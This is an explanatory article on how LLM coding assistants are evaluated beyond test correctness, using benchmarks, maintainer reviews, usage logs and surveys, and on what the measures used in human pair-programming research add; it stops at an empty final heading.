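# How LLM coding assistants are evaluated beyond correctness, and how the measures compare with those of pair programming

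## What does a correctness test leave out?

A coding assistant helps a person write software using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text and source code to predict what comes next. Researchers and companies mostly judge these assistants by correctness, which they measure by running the model's code and counting how often it passes a set of tests. But a developer also has to read the code, fit it into a project and repair it later, and a pass rate doesn't measure how difficult those tasks are. Researchers have therefore proposed also measuring the time a developer saves, the quality of the collaboration, how well the developer understands the finished code and the creativity of the work. They had already studied some of these in pair programming, in which two people write code together at one computer.

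### Completion tools, chatbots and coding agents

A completion tool suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, is the best-known early example. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) gives an example in which a developer types the opening line of a function called `add_two_numbers`, with inputs `a` and `b`, and the tool proposes `return a + b`. The developer can accept the suggestion with a keystroke or keep typing. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Echoes of AI* that such tools mostly react to what the developer is doing and draw only on nearby code.

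A developer using a chatbot describes a problem in ordinary language and gets back an explanation or a whole function. ChatGPT made this popular from November 2022. Many people still copy the answer from a web browser into their project, though editors such as Cursor soon added a chat window.

A coding agent needs less input from the developer while it works. Given a request such as "fix this bug", an agent like Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex makes a plan, searches the project, edits files, runs the tests and revises its work until it meets a stopping condition. The developer writes the request and checks the result, which *Agentic Education* (2026) describes as a shift from driver to reviewer. Copilot now has an agent mode too, so the distinction between agents and other assistants is becoming less clear. Agent use has also grown quickly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37%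 of respondents used AI agents daily at work in April 2026, compared with 14% in the 2025 survey.

These differences affect what evaluators can measure. A completion tool can provide a record of many small decisions to accept or ignore a suggestion, while an agent may leave one conversation and one large code change.

### How researchers test for correctness

The basic correctness test is the unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the output. A unit test for `add_two_numbers` might pass in 2 and 3 and check that the result is 5.

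Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a widely used collection of such tests, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. It contains 164 hand-written Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. Earlier work had often compared the model's code with a reference solution, word by word. That method can give a low score to a program that behaves identically to the reference but is written differently, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

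An LLM can produce different code each time it attempts a problem, so a single attempt gives a noisy result. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated solutions passes the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues took the measure from Kulal and colleagues (2019) and gave it a better estimator. For each problem they generate n solutions, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and calculate:

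pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all problems.

Suppose a model writes 10 solutions to a problem and 3 of them pass. For k = 1, 7 of the 10 possible selections fail, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five solutions from the ten, and 21 of those selections contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the five attempts are instead treated as independent draws, each with a 0.30 chance of passing, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832.

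The model in this example scores higher at k = 5 than at k = 1 only because it has more attempts. OpenAI's 2021 Codex model likewise solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. A high pass@100 is useful to a developer only if something picks out the working solution, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues compare the score to a choice by an oracle that already knows the tests. Someone using a completion tool typically sees one suggestion and has no tests for it yet, so pass@1 matches their situation more closely.

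The score also depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes a version of HumanEval with many more tests. Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, because some faulty code had passed the original tests.

HumanEval problems stand alone, whereas most professional programming happens inside a large existing project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that a human contributor had already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, 438,000 lines on average, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the existing files. The evaluators apply the patch and run two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed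 after it, so it checks whether the patch resolves the issue. The second, with a median of 51 tests, checks whether the patch has broken existing features. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

In 2024 OpenAI published a screened set of 500 of these tasks, called SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that some of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The rate among all 500 is presumably lower, since the audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed. In one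 task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The second reason is contamination. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce original fixes or details of the task wording for some tasks, which is evidence that it had seen those tasks in training.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space, while the hidden test required two.

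### Correct code can be useless, and failing code can help

Better tests would fix those faults, but they would not show whether a developer wants the code. For example, a project may already have a well-tested routine for reading dates. Asked to fix a bug in one form, an assistant might write a second date routine, sixty lines long, just for that form. Even if every test passed, a colleague reviewing the change would probably reject it, because the team would then have two routines to maintain.

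METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reject code that passes the tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three of the SWE-bench projects without being told where each patch came from. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some broke the project's coding standards, some damaged other code, and some did not solve the reported problem. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes judged by the tests and about 8 minutes judged by the maintainers, although the narrow range of task lengths makes both figures rough.

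Human review is also a noisy standard. The same maintainers approved only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and METR adjusted its main results for this. The agents, the newest of which dates from 2025, had a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. It concludes only that a pass rate overstates how much of an agent's work a project would accept without changes.

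*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite case, code that fails its tests but still helps. In one example, the task was about counting even and odd numbers. The model's code failed the tests, so it scored zero on pass@1, the same as useless code. Programmers still found it useful because they could fix it by adding a call to `abs`, which removes the minus sign from a negative number.

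Dibia and colleagues recruited 49 professional programmers to rate code of this kind. Of 213 generated solutions that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90, or 42%, as at least somewhat useful. They rated only 2 of the 77 solutions that passed as less than somewhat useful. Ratings of value correlated very strongly with ratings of how little effort a correction would take (0.94, where 1 is a perfect match), and slightly less strongly with perceived accuracy (0.87). The study shows that code can fail its tests and still be useful, but the 42% is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday work. The researchers deliberately chose many problems on which the tests and a measure of textual similarity disagreed, and the programmers judged solutions to short exercises that they did not have to finish.

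Reiter, in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?*, lists other qualities that SWE-bench does not cover: whether the code is clear and easy to maintain, how long it takes to debug, whether it is secure, how fast it runs, and how well the model works with human developers. Test writers could add checks for speed or known security holes. A check for how well the model works with people would be harder to add, because no person takes part in the test. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, observed that evaluations of coding agents still relied largely on fixed benchmarks like SWE-bench.

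### Proxies, logs and questionnaires

Researchers can't measure usefulness or understanding directly, so they use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the one that matters. Borg and colleagues, for instance, wanted to know whether code written with an assistant is maintainable, meaning easy to correct and adapt later. They asked developers who had not written the code to add a feature to it and timed the work, reasoning that maintainable code should take less time to change.

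A measure is valid to the degree that it captures what it is named after. *Is AI the better programming partner?* (Ma, Wu and Koedinger, 2023) gives an example of doubtful validity, an earlier study that measured productivity by the number of lines of code added. With Copilot, one press of the tab key can add several lines, so the count is likely to rise whether or not the developer gets more done.

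Proxies for a developer's experience come from logged behaviour and self-report. Logged behaviour is what the software records, such as which suggestions a developer accepts and how long a task takes. Self-report is what developers say when asked, often on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It includes perceived productivity, which is how productive developers say they are. A log can show that a developer accepted a suggestion, but not why or whether the suggestion was any good. Questionnaires can measure satisfaction and mental strain, which leave little trace in a log, but developers can be wrong about their own speed.

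### Pair programming and the origin of the question

Pair programming entered software engineering in the 1990s. In its original form, two programmers work on the same task at one computer with one keyboard. The driver types the code while the navigator reviews it, helps plan and debug, and suggests alternatives. Many pairs swap roles at intervals. Researchers have since studied the benefits and drawbacks of pairing in companies and classrooms.

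GitHub advertised Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". Ma and colleagues report the objection that this comparison is superficial, because the conversation that makes human pairs effective disappears. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that the comparison suits completion tools and chatbots, but that using an agent is closer to working with a fellow engineer. Even so, measures developed for human pairs might also work for a person and an assistant.

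*An Engineering Perspective on Writing Assistants for Productivity and Creative Code*, a short 2023 paper by two Google researchers, Murillo and D'Angelo, for a workshop on intelligent writing assistants, sorted the metrics then in use for code into behavioural and attitudinal ones. The behavioural metrics include the number of suggestions a developer accepts per day, the share of new code that comes from accepted suggestions, and persistence, or how much accepted code stays unchanged. The attitudinal metrics are perceived utility and perceived productivity. Murillo and D'Angelo described creativity and collaboration as under-explored, and pointed to research on fiction in which professional authors enjoyed brainstorming with an assistant but did not want to hand the creative process over to it. They also noted that code has a more rigid structure than prose and has to run.

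Murillo and D’Angelo call for research on creativity, but the metrics they list come from other people's studies, and none of them measures it. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the paper's contribution when they cite it as having proposed metrics for "creative code writing assistants", although Murillo and D’Angelo do say in their conclusion that they propose measurements.

Ma and colleagues complained more broadly that studies of programming with AI used a narrower range of measures than the older research on human pairs. They called for AI studies to use more of the valid measures from that research. They also called for a kind of experiment they had not found, comparing human pairs, people working with an AI assistant, and people working alone on the same task.

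## How is pair programming between two people measured?

Researchers have timed pairs of programmers, tested their code, compared their exam results and recorded their conversations. *A Systematic Mapping Study of Empirical Studies* (Vanhanen and Mäntylä, 2013) sorts 154 papers on professional programmers into 18 factors. It treats productivity and quality as the main effects of pairing. Other factors describe the session, such as how the partners talk and how often they swap roles, or the developers, such as what they know about the project and how they feel about pairing. Researchers had studied productivity, quality, communication and knowledge most thoroughly. For many of the other factors, few studies compared one way of working with another.

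### Quality, learning, satisfaction and cost

The simplest measure of quality is the percentage of tests that a program passes. Another is defect density, usually given as the number of defects per thousand lines of code. Six defects in a 300-line program give a density of 20, and the same six in a 200-line program give 30. A pair that writes more compact code can therefore look worse without making more mistakes. Ma and colleagues also list readability, code complexity and expert opinion among the quality measures in use. An expert can notice a clumsy design that no test would catch, but experts may disagree about it.

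The result can also depend on whether researchers count defects before system testing or after delivery. Vanhanen and Lassenius had three teams of pairs and two teams of solo programmers carry out the same 400-hour project. The pairs wrote code with fewer defects, but they tested the complete system less carefully and delivered more defects, perhaps because they relied too much on their checking during coding. With only five teams, either difference could be due to the particular people involved.

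In classrooms, researchers measure learning by assignment grades, exam scores, pass rates and retention (the share of students who stay on the course). Individual exams measure each student's learning better than paired assignments do, because one partner may have done most of the work on an assignment. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which paired students earned higher grades and exam scores, and one by Maguire and colleagues (2014) in which women's exam results improved more than men's. Retention is a less direct measure of learning, since a student might stay because working with a partner makes the course more pleasant.

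Researchers measure satisfaction with questionnaires, and pairs usually report higher satisfaction than people working alone. Thomas and colleagues (2003) found that students who were more confident in their programming enjoyed pairing less.

Pairing also takes time that a record of programming time leaves out. Someone has to match the partners, find hours when both are free, settle conflicts and work out what each person contributed. Teachers make up some of this time by marking one assignment for every two students.

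### Duration, effort and speed

Ma and colleagues use "productivity" as a general term for several measures of time and output. Duration is the time from starting a task to finishing it. Effort is the total person-hours, so for a pair it is twice the duration. Other researchers fix the time and count the tasks people finish, or divide the lines of code they write by person-hours.

Suppose a solo programmer finishes a task in 100 minutes and a pair finishes it in 71. The pair needed 29% less time. Padberg and Müller, in *Analyzing the Cost and Benefit of Pair Programming*, use a metric called the pair speed advantage, which is the solo time divided by the pair's time. Here it is 100/71, or about 1.4. But both partners worked for 71 minutes, so the task took 142 person-minutes, 42% more than it took the solo programmer. In general:

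pair effort / solo effort = 2 / speed advantage

A pair therefore has to finish in half the time to match a solo programmer on effort. In the example, a manager with a deadline would see a task finished 29 minutes early, while one with a fixed budget would see the same result as a 42% increase in cost.

### Experiments that compare pairs with solo programmers

In one of the earliest experiments, John Nosek of Temple University gave 15 professional programmers, five working alone and ten in pairs, 45 minutes to write a program for a stock trading firm (*Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 1997). The program had to analyse a database, write the errors to a file and report certain errors to system administrators. The pairs finished sooner, wrote better programs and enjoyed the work more. Nosek conceded that the pairs were not twice as fast, but argued that they didn't need to be, because the first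 company to release a good product often wins.

Later accounts of this experiment give different numbers. *Pair Programming vs Side by Side Programming* reports that the pairs needed about 30% less time and 40% more effort, which is close to the worked example above. Williams, Kessler and colleagues (2000), in *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming*, report that the pairs were 40% faster and spent 60% more minutes. These last two figures are inconsistent, because effort should rise by 20% if "40% faster" means 40% less time, or by about 43% if it means 1.4 times as fast. The individuals took about 41% longer than the pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in such a small group.

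Williams and colleagues ran a longer experiment in 1999 with 41 senior students at the University of Utah. Thirteen students worked alone and 28 worked in pairs on four assignments over six weeks. The students recorded their own hours, and a teaching assistant ran automated tests on their programs. The pairs passed between 86.4% and 94.4% of the tests, depending on the assignment, while the individuals passed between 70.4% and 78.1%.

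On the first assignment, the pairs spent 60% more person-hours than the individuals. The extra effort later fell to as little as 15%, so the pairs went from working 1.25 times as fast as the individuals to about 1.74 times as fast. Williams and colleagues call this period of adjustment "pair jelling". By the end of the second assignment, all the students said they had overcome the urge to grab the mouse or keyboard from their partner. An experiment that lasts an hour or a day may therefore underestimate what an established pair can do. Vanhanen and Lassenius saw a similar pattern in their teams, where pairing took much more effort on the first tasks but the differences were small later.

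Williams and colleagues add that their figures are unfair to the pairs, because the individuals' code failed more tests and would have taken extra hours to bring up to the pairs' standard. This objection is reasonable, since a comparison of effort should hold quality constant. But all 28 students in the pairs had said they wanted to try pairing, while the solo group included the six students who had not. Two of the four authors, Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries, had also helped to develop Extreme Programming, a method that requires programmers to write all production code in pairs.

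A much larger experiment gave a less favourable result. For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for one day each. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. They made four changes to a program that runs a coffee machine, each building on the one before. The researchers assigned people at random to one of two versions of the program. In the simpler version, one central part of the code controls almost everything. In the more complex version, many parts share the control. Two reviewers independently checked every solution. Arisholm (2008), in *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, gives these differences between pairs and individuals:

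| Group | Duration | Effort | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −8% | +84% | +7% |
| Simpler version | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| More complex version | +6% | +112% | +48% |
| Juniors | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Intermediates | −28% | +43% | +4% |
| Seniors | −9% | +83% | −8% |

For the whole group, only the increase in effort was statistically significant. On the simpler version, pairs saved time, and the drop in correctness could have been due to chance. On the more complex version, pairs saved no time but got a higher share of solutions right. Most of that gain came from the juniors, whose share was 149% higher in pairs than alone.

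"Complexity" here means that control is shared, with the program's steps spread across many parts. Some experts regard this as the better design, but in Arisholm's earlier experiments only senior developers seemed able to benefit from it. Arisholm attributes this to novices tracing through code step by step, which is harder when the steps are spread out. The result may not carry over to a task that is complex for another reason, such as a difficult algorithm.

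The experiment also did not assign people at random to work alone or in pairs. The individuals took part in 2001 and 2002 and the pairs in 2004 and 2005. Arisholm and colleagues gave everyone the same preliminary task and used the completion times to adjust for differences in skill, but this could not correct for everything else that might have changed in three years.

All three experiments compare pairs with the average solo programmer. A pair has an advantage here because the stronger partner can take over. If two people would score 60 and 80 alone and 75 together, the pair beats their average of 70, but the better programmer would have done better alone. *Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?* addresses this by grouping individual programmers into "nominal pairs", who are paired only on paper and work separately. A thesis with a similar design, *Task Complexity And Effectiveness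 Of Pair Programming*, compares real pairs with the best and the second-best member of each nominal pair.

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. Results from experiments with different tasks and scoring systems can't simply be averaged, so a meta-analysis usually divides the difference between the groups in each experiment by the spread of the scores. Hannay and colleagues found that pairing had a small positive effect on quality, a medium positive effect on duration (pairs finished sooner) and a medium negative effect on effort (pairs used more person-hours). All three effects were statistically significant.

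However, the results varied considerably between studies, and Hannay and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The averages also combine different effects for simple and complex tasks. Pairs tended to finish simple tasks sooner but with lower quality, and to produce higher-quality work on complex tasks but with much more effort, so a team may not get both faster and better work from the same pair.

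### Talk and role switching

Outcomes show how well a pair did but not why, so other researchers study what happens during the session. One measure is the share of time that partners spend talking. Ma and colleagues report that Plonka and colleagues (2011) found communication to be the main activity of professional pairs for about a third of the time. Talking makes the partners concentrate and explain their reasoning. The share alone does not distinguish a useful explanation from a long argument about a trivial detail, so researchers also classify what the partners say.

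Freudenberg and colleagues (2007) classified pair programmers' talk by its level of detail. "You've missed a semicolon" is very detailed, "customers should be able to cancel an order" is very general, and "this function should check the stock before it charges the card" is in between. They found a lot of talk at this intermediate level and argued that it is the key to pair programming's success.

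Freudenberg and colleagues also found that the driver and the navigator worked at similar levels of abstraction. This conflicts with the usual account, in which the driver deals with details while the navigator thinks ahead. Williams and colleagues describe the roles this way, and Prechelt, a software engineering researcher in Berlin, calls parts of their description "highly misleading" in his lecture slides. If Freudenberg and colleagues are right, an observer who knows who has the keyboard still knows little about what each person is thinking.

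Observers can easily record who has the keyboard by timing how long each partner types and counting how often they switch. Teachers recommend regular switching so that both students stay involved and neither has to do all the typing. Frequent switching is consistent with balanced work, but partners who switch every ten minutes because of a classroom rule may still leave all the decisions to one person.

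Murphy and colleagues (2010) used transactive analysis to study how partners respond to each other's reasoning while debugging. A completion finishes or extends the partner's thought, and a critique points out a problem with it. If one student says, "The loop stops too early, so...", the reply "so it never reaches the last item" is a completion, while "no, it stops at the right place, but the total is wrong" is a critique. Pairs that used more completions attempted more problems, and pairs that used more critiques had more success in debugging. These correlations don't establish that teaching students to criticise each other would help them fix more bugs, because a student who already understands a bug is also better able to criticise a wrong explanation of it.

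### How observers code a session

To produce measures like these, researchers first record a session and transcribe what the partners say. They then divide the transcript into utterances (short stretches of speech by one person) and label each one using a written list of categories. This labeling is called coding, but it doesn't involve writing software. Kuttal and colleagues (2021), for example, sorted talk into six topics, including the code, errors in it, the programming language and the editing tool.

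The labels require judgement, so a second observer usually codes some of the same material independently. The simplest check is the percentage of utterances to which both gave the same label, but this can look impressive when one label is very common. Suppose two observers sort 100 utterances into "code" and "tool" and agree on 86. If each used "code" 80 times, chance alone would produce agreement on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

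kappa = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so a kappa of 0.56 is much weaker agreement than 86% makes it seem. Even a kappa near 1 would show only that two people can apply the labels consistently. The measure is valid only if the labels are related to something that matters, such as finding bugs or learning.

### Knowledge-transfer episodes

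Partners rarely explain something in a single utterance, so Franz Zieris and Lutz Prechelt developed a method that divides a session into episodes. Each episode is a sequence of utterances about one topic that a partner needs to know about. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail, then adapts it to GitHub Copilot.

The method starts from a knowledge gap, a difference between what a person knows and what a member of the pair considers relevant to the work. Any attempt to close the gap counts as knowledge transfer, whether or not it succeeds. An episode begins when someone asks for knowledge or offers it. The customer is the person who needs the knowledge. The partners only have to believe there is a gap, so an episode can begin with an explanation of something the customer already knows.

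Welter and colleagues define the length of an episode as the number of utterances in it, including those in any episode nested inside it, and the depth as its level of nesting. Suppose Ana asks Ben how to read data from the project's database. While he is explaining, an error message appears because Ana hasn't installed a necessary package. They spend four utterances fixing that and then go back to the database. If the whole exchange has twelve utterances, the database episode has a length of 12 and a depth of 1, and the package episode has a length of 4 and a depth of 2.

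Zieris and Prechelt also classify each episode by how it ends. An episode is "transferred" if Ana receives the knowledge she needed, "gave up" if she and Ben abandon the attempt because it is too difficult or frustrating, "lost sight" if they drift to another subject and never return, and "unnecessary" if they decide that Ana doesn't need the knowledge after all.

This describes learning in more detail than an exam score does, because it identifies the exchange in which one partner tried to teach the other something. But observers have to infer how the exchange ended from what the partners say and do. Ana might say "I get it" to be polite, or understand the explanation and forget it by the following week. A later exam would detect both problems.

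Observers also have to agree on where an episode starts and stops, as well as on its label. Vanhanen and Mäntylä faced a similar problem when they extracted passages about different factors from papers. In a sample of 17 papers, both authors identified the same 53 items and put 49 of them under the same factor, which is 92% agreement. But one author also found eight items that the other had not, and the other found nine. Counting those as disagreements, they agreed on 49 of 70 items, or 70%. All the differences concerned items that they considered of minor relevance. Reporting agreement only on the labels of episodes could hide disagreements of the same kind.

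### Conditions that change the result

Task complexity is the condition with the most evidence, although the studies do not all agree. Sison (2009) found that pairs had a lower defect density than solo programmers on complex code but not on simple code. The experiment by Arisholm and colleagues and the meta-analysis show the same pattern. However, Vanhanen and Lassenius found that complexity did not affect how much extra effort their pairs needed.

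The partners' skills also affect how well pairing works. Salleh, Mendes and Grundy (2011), in *Empirical Studies of Pair Programming*, reviewed research on pairs in higher education and found that pairing improved quality more when the partners had similar skills. Chong and Hurlbutt (2007) reported that a novice working with an expert may stop taking part. But Jensen (2005) described professional partners who worked together badly despite having nearly equal ability; both held strong opinions. Lui and Chan (2006) found that pairing increased the productivity of novices more than that of experts, but two novices may have nobody to ask when both are stuck.

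Hannay and colleagues found in a separate 2010 paper that personality traits only modestly predicted a pair's performance. Expertise, task complexity and the country where the programmers worked were better predictors.

A pair can also fail through free-riding, in which one partner does all the work. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which free-riding reduced both satisfaction and learning. If one student writes an excellent program while the other looks at a phone, the tests passed, the assignment grade and the recorded effort (twice the duration) will be the same as for two students who worked together. A separate exam or a recording of the session could reveal the difference.

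### Weaknesses in the research

Many of these results come from students. Vanhanen and Mäntylä excluded 167 of 330 otherwise suitable papers because the programmers in them were not professionals, and they note that only five of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis by Hannay and colleagues used professionals. *Personality-based pair programming*, a 2025 study, still relied mainly on undergraduates. Arisholm and colleagues found that pairing improved correctness far more for the juniors they hired than for the seniors, so results from students may exaggerate the benefit to experienced teams.

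Individual studies also contradict one another. Vanhanen and Lassenius list earlier experiments in which pairing increased effort by about 100%, by 42%, and by 60% at first, falling to 15%. Pairs that needed 100% more effort took as long as one programmer working alone, while those that needed 15% more finished in little more than half the time. Differences in the tasks, the programmers' experience and how long they had to get used to each other could explain much of this range. Chance could also explain some of it in groups as small as Nosek's.

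Reviewers who define productivity differently can also draw opposite conclusions. Alves de Lima Salge and Berente (2016) concluded that pairing increases productivity in industry, whereas Hannay and colleagues found that it increases effort. Both findings can be true if productivity means finishing sooner. If it means output per person-hour, a pair that takes 29% less time than a solo programmer is about 30% less productive.

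## Do accepted suggestions and code scores show usefulness?

In pair programming, researchers have to record the session and go through the transcript to find out which of a partner's ideas a programmer used. A completion tool makes this easier because it logs every suggestion it displays and whether the developer accepts it. A company can collect these logs from thousands of people without interrupting them. Other measures don't need a user, because they compare an assistant's code with a reference solution or score how easy the code is to read. All of these measures are proxies for usefulness, and researchers have checked them against developers' opinions and how developers spend their time.

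### Four counts from the log

The most common measure is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the developer accepts:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

A second count, which Murillo and D’Angelo list as "daily completions per user", ignores the suggestions that developers turned down. It shows how much people use the tool, but not how often its suggestions are unwelcome:

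daily accepted completions per user = suggestions accepted in a day / number of users that day

Persistence measures what happens to a suggestion after the developer accepts it:

persistence = accepted suggestions still unchanged after a set time / suggestions accepted

Finally, a company can calculate how much of the new code came from the tool:

share of new code = characters added by accepting suggestions / all new characters

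Suppose a completion tool shows a developer 100 suggestions in one day. She accepts 60 of them, and 15 of those are still unchanged ten minutes later. Her acceptance rate is 60%, her daily count of accepted suggestions is 60, and her persistence rate is 25% (15 of 60). If the accepted suggestions contained 3,000 characters and she typed another 1,000 herself, 75% of the new code came from the tool.

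Three of these numbers make the tool look very useful, but the low persistence is hard to interpret because two different situations would produce the same log. She may have kept accepting bad code that she then had to repair, or she may have accepted rough drafts on purpose because changing them was quicker than starting from scratch.

The acceptance rate also depends on whether the company counts suggestions or lines. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that developers at ZoomInfo accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines. A gap like this appears when people accept short suggestions more often than long ones. For example, someone who accepts a one-line suggestion and rejects a four-line one has accepted 50% of the suggestions but 20% of the lines.

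### Acceptance and perceived productivity

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub, which makes Copilot, tested which of these counts best matched developers' own opinions of their productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 people using a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 of the responses to four weeks of usage logs. People rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 to 5. The average of the 12 ratings was the score for perceived productivity.

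Across these users, average persistence was 64% after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. Many of the changes were small. When Ziegler and colleagues also counted suggestions in which developers had changed less than about a third of the text, the ten-minute figure rose to 76%.

They then calculated how closely each count correlated with perceived productivity:

| Measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
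|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions per hour of use | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour of use | 0.16 |
| Persistence after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Persistence after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, but 0.24 is still weak. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's scores (0.24 squared).

Persistence may have done badly partly because its formula counts only accepted suggestions. A developer who accepts two suggestions in a month and keeps both has a persistence of 100%, although the tool has hardly helped. Multiplying persistence by the acceptance rate solves this problem by giving the share of all displayed suggestions that survive. In the example above, that share is 15%. But the correlation between this share at ten minutes and perceived productivity was 0.17, still lower than that of the acceptance rate alone.

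Ziegler and colleagues had expected persistence to do better, because a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion wastes time reading and deleting it. They concluded that a suggestion can be valuable as a template. A flawed draft of a difficult function may show the developer how to begin, which can help more than a correct but obvious line that saves only a few keystrokes.

The survey can't show that accepting more suggestions makes developers more productive. People who already like Copilot may both accept more of its suggestions and give it higher ratings. Only about 12% of the people emailed were included in the analysis, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured how productive developers felt, which can differ from how fast they work.

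Acceptance rates vary with the users as well as the tool. Among Copilot users in the United States, the average was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. Ziegler and colleagues found that the day itself had little to do with the difference. People who did most of their programming at weekends accepted more suggestions, and people who usually worked on weekdays accepted fewer than normal when they programmed on a Saturday. A tool that is popular for personal projects could therefore have a higher acceptance rate than an equally good tool used mostly at work.

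### The work before and after acceptance

Accepting a suggestion takes an instant, but developers also spend time prompting the tool, reading its output and fixing its mistakes. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how long this work takes. They asked 21 programmers to spend up to 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing between one logged event and the next. The 12 activities they could choose from included writing new code, looking up documentation and "prompt crafting" (wording a comment or a line of code to get a particular suggestion). The programmers applied 3,137 labels in total.

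Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14.1%. In the 2024 version of their paper, Mozannar and colleagues also give figures for editing the last accepted suggestion (11.9%), writing prompts (11.6%) and waiting for Copilot (4.2%). Activities that existed only because of Copilot together took 51.5% of the session.

Some of the work counted in that figure replaced typing or searching the web, so the figure doesn't measure how much time Copilot added. The study can't show how much time Copilot saved or wasted overall, because nobody did the tasks without it. Seventeen of the 21 programmers believed it had helped them finish faster.

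The labels also show that accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean approving of it. Programmers sometimes accepted code before checking it, either to read it with the editor's colour highlighting or to see what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of the ones they had checked first. A log that stops at acceptance also underestimates the time they spent checking. For the suggestions they accepted unchecked, the average checking time rose from about 3 seconds to about 15 when Mozannar and colleagues included checking done after acceptance.

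As a measure of usefulness, the acceptance rate is too high when programmers accept suggestions without checking them, and too low when they pass over some suggestions before getting one they can use. Programmers accepted only 10.7% of the suggestions Copilot offered while they were still writing a prompt, but 81.3% of their attempts at writing a prompt ended with an accepted suggestion. One programmer wanted the position of the largest value in a table, but Copilot suggested code that found the value itself. The programmer reworded the one-line comment and accepted the next suggestion, which worked. The acceptance rate for this exchange is only 50%.

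Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive for a period such as ten minutes, so that unchecked acceptances don't inflate the result. GitHub's survey found no correlation between a very similar measure, persistence after ten minutes, and perceived productivity. The recommendation is compatible with this finding. Persistence can detect code that a developer accepted hastily and soon replaced, but it also penalises a helpful draft that the developer later rewrites. It therefore reflects how finished the suggestions were more than how much they helped.

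### How a company can inflate the acceptance rate

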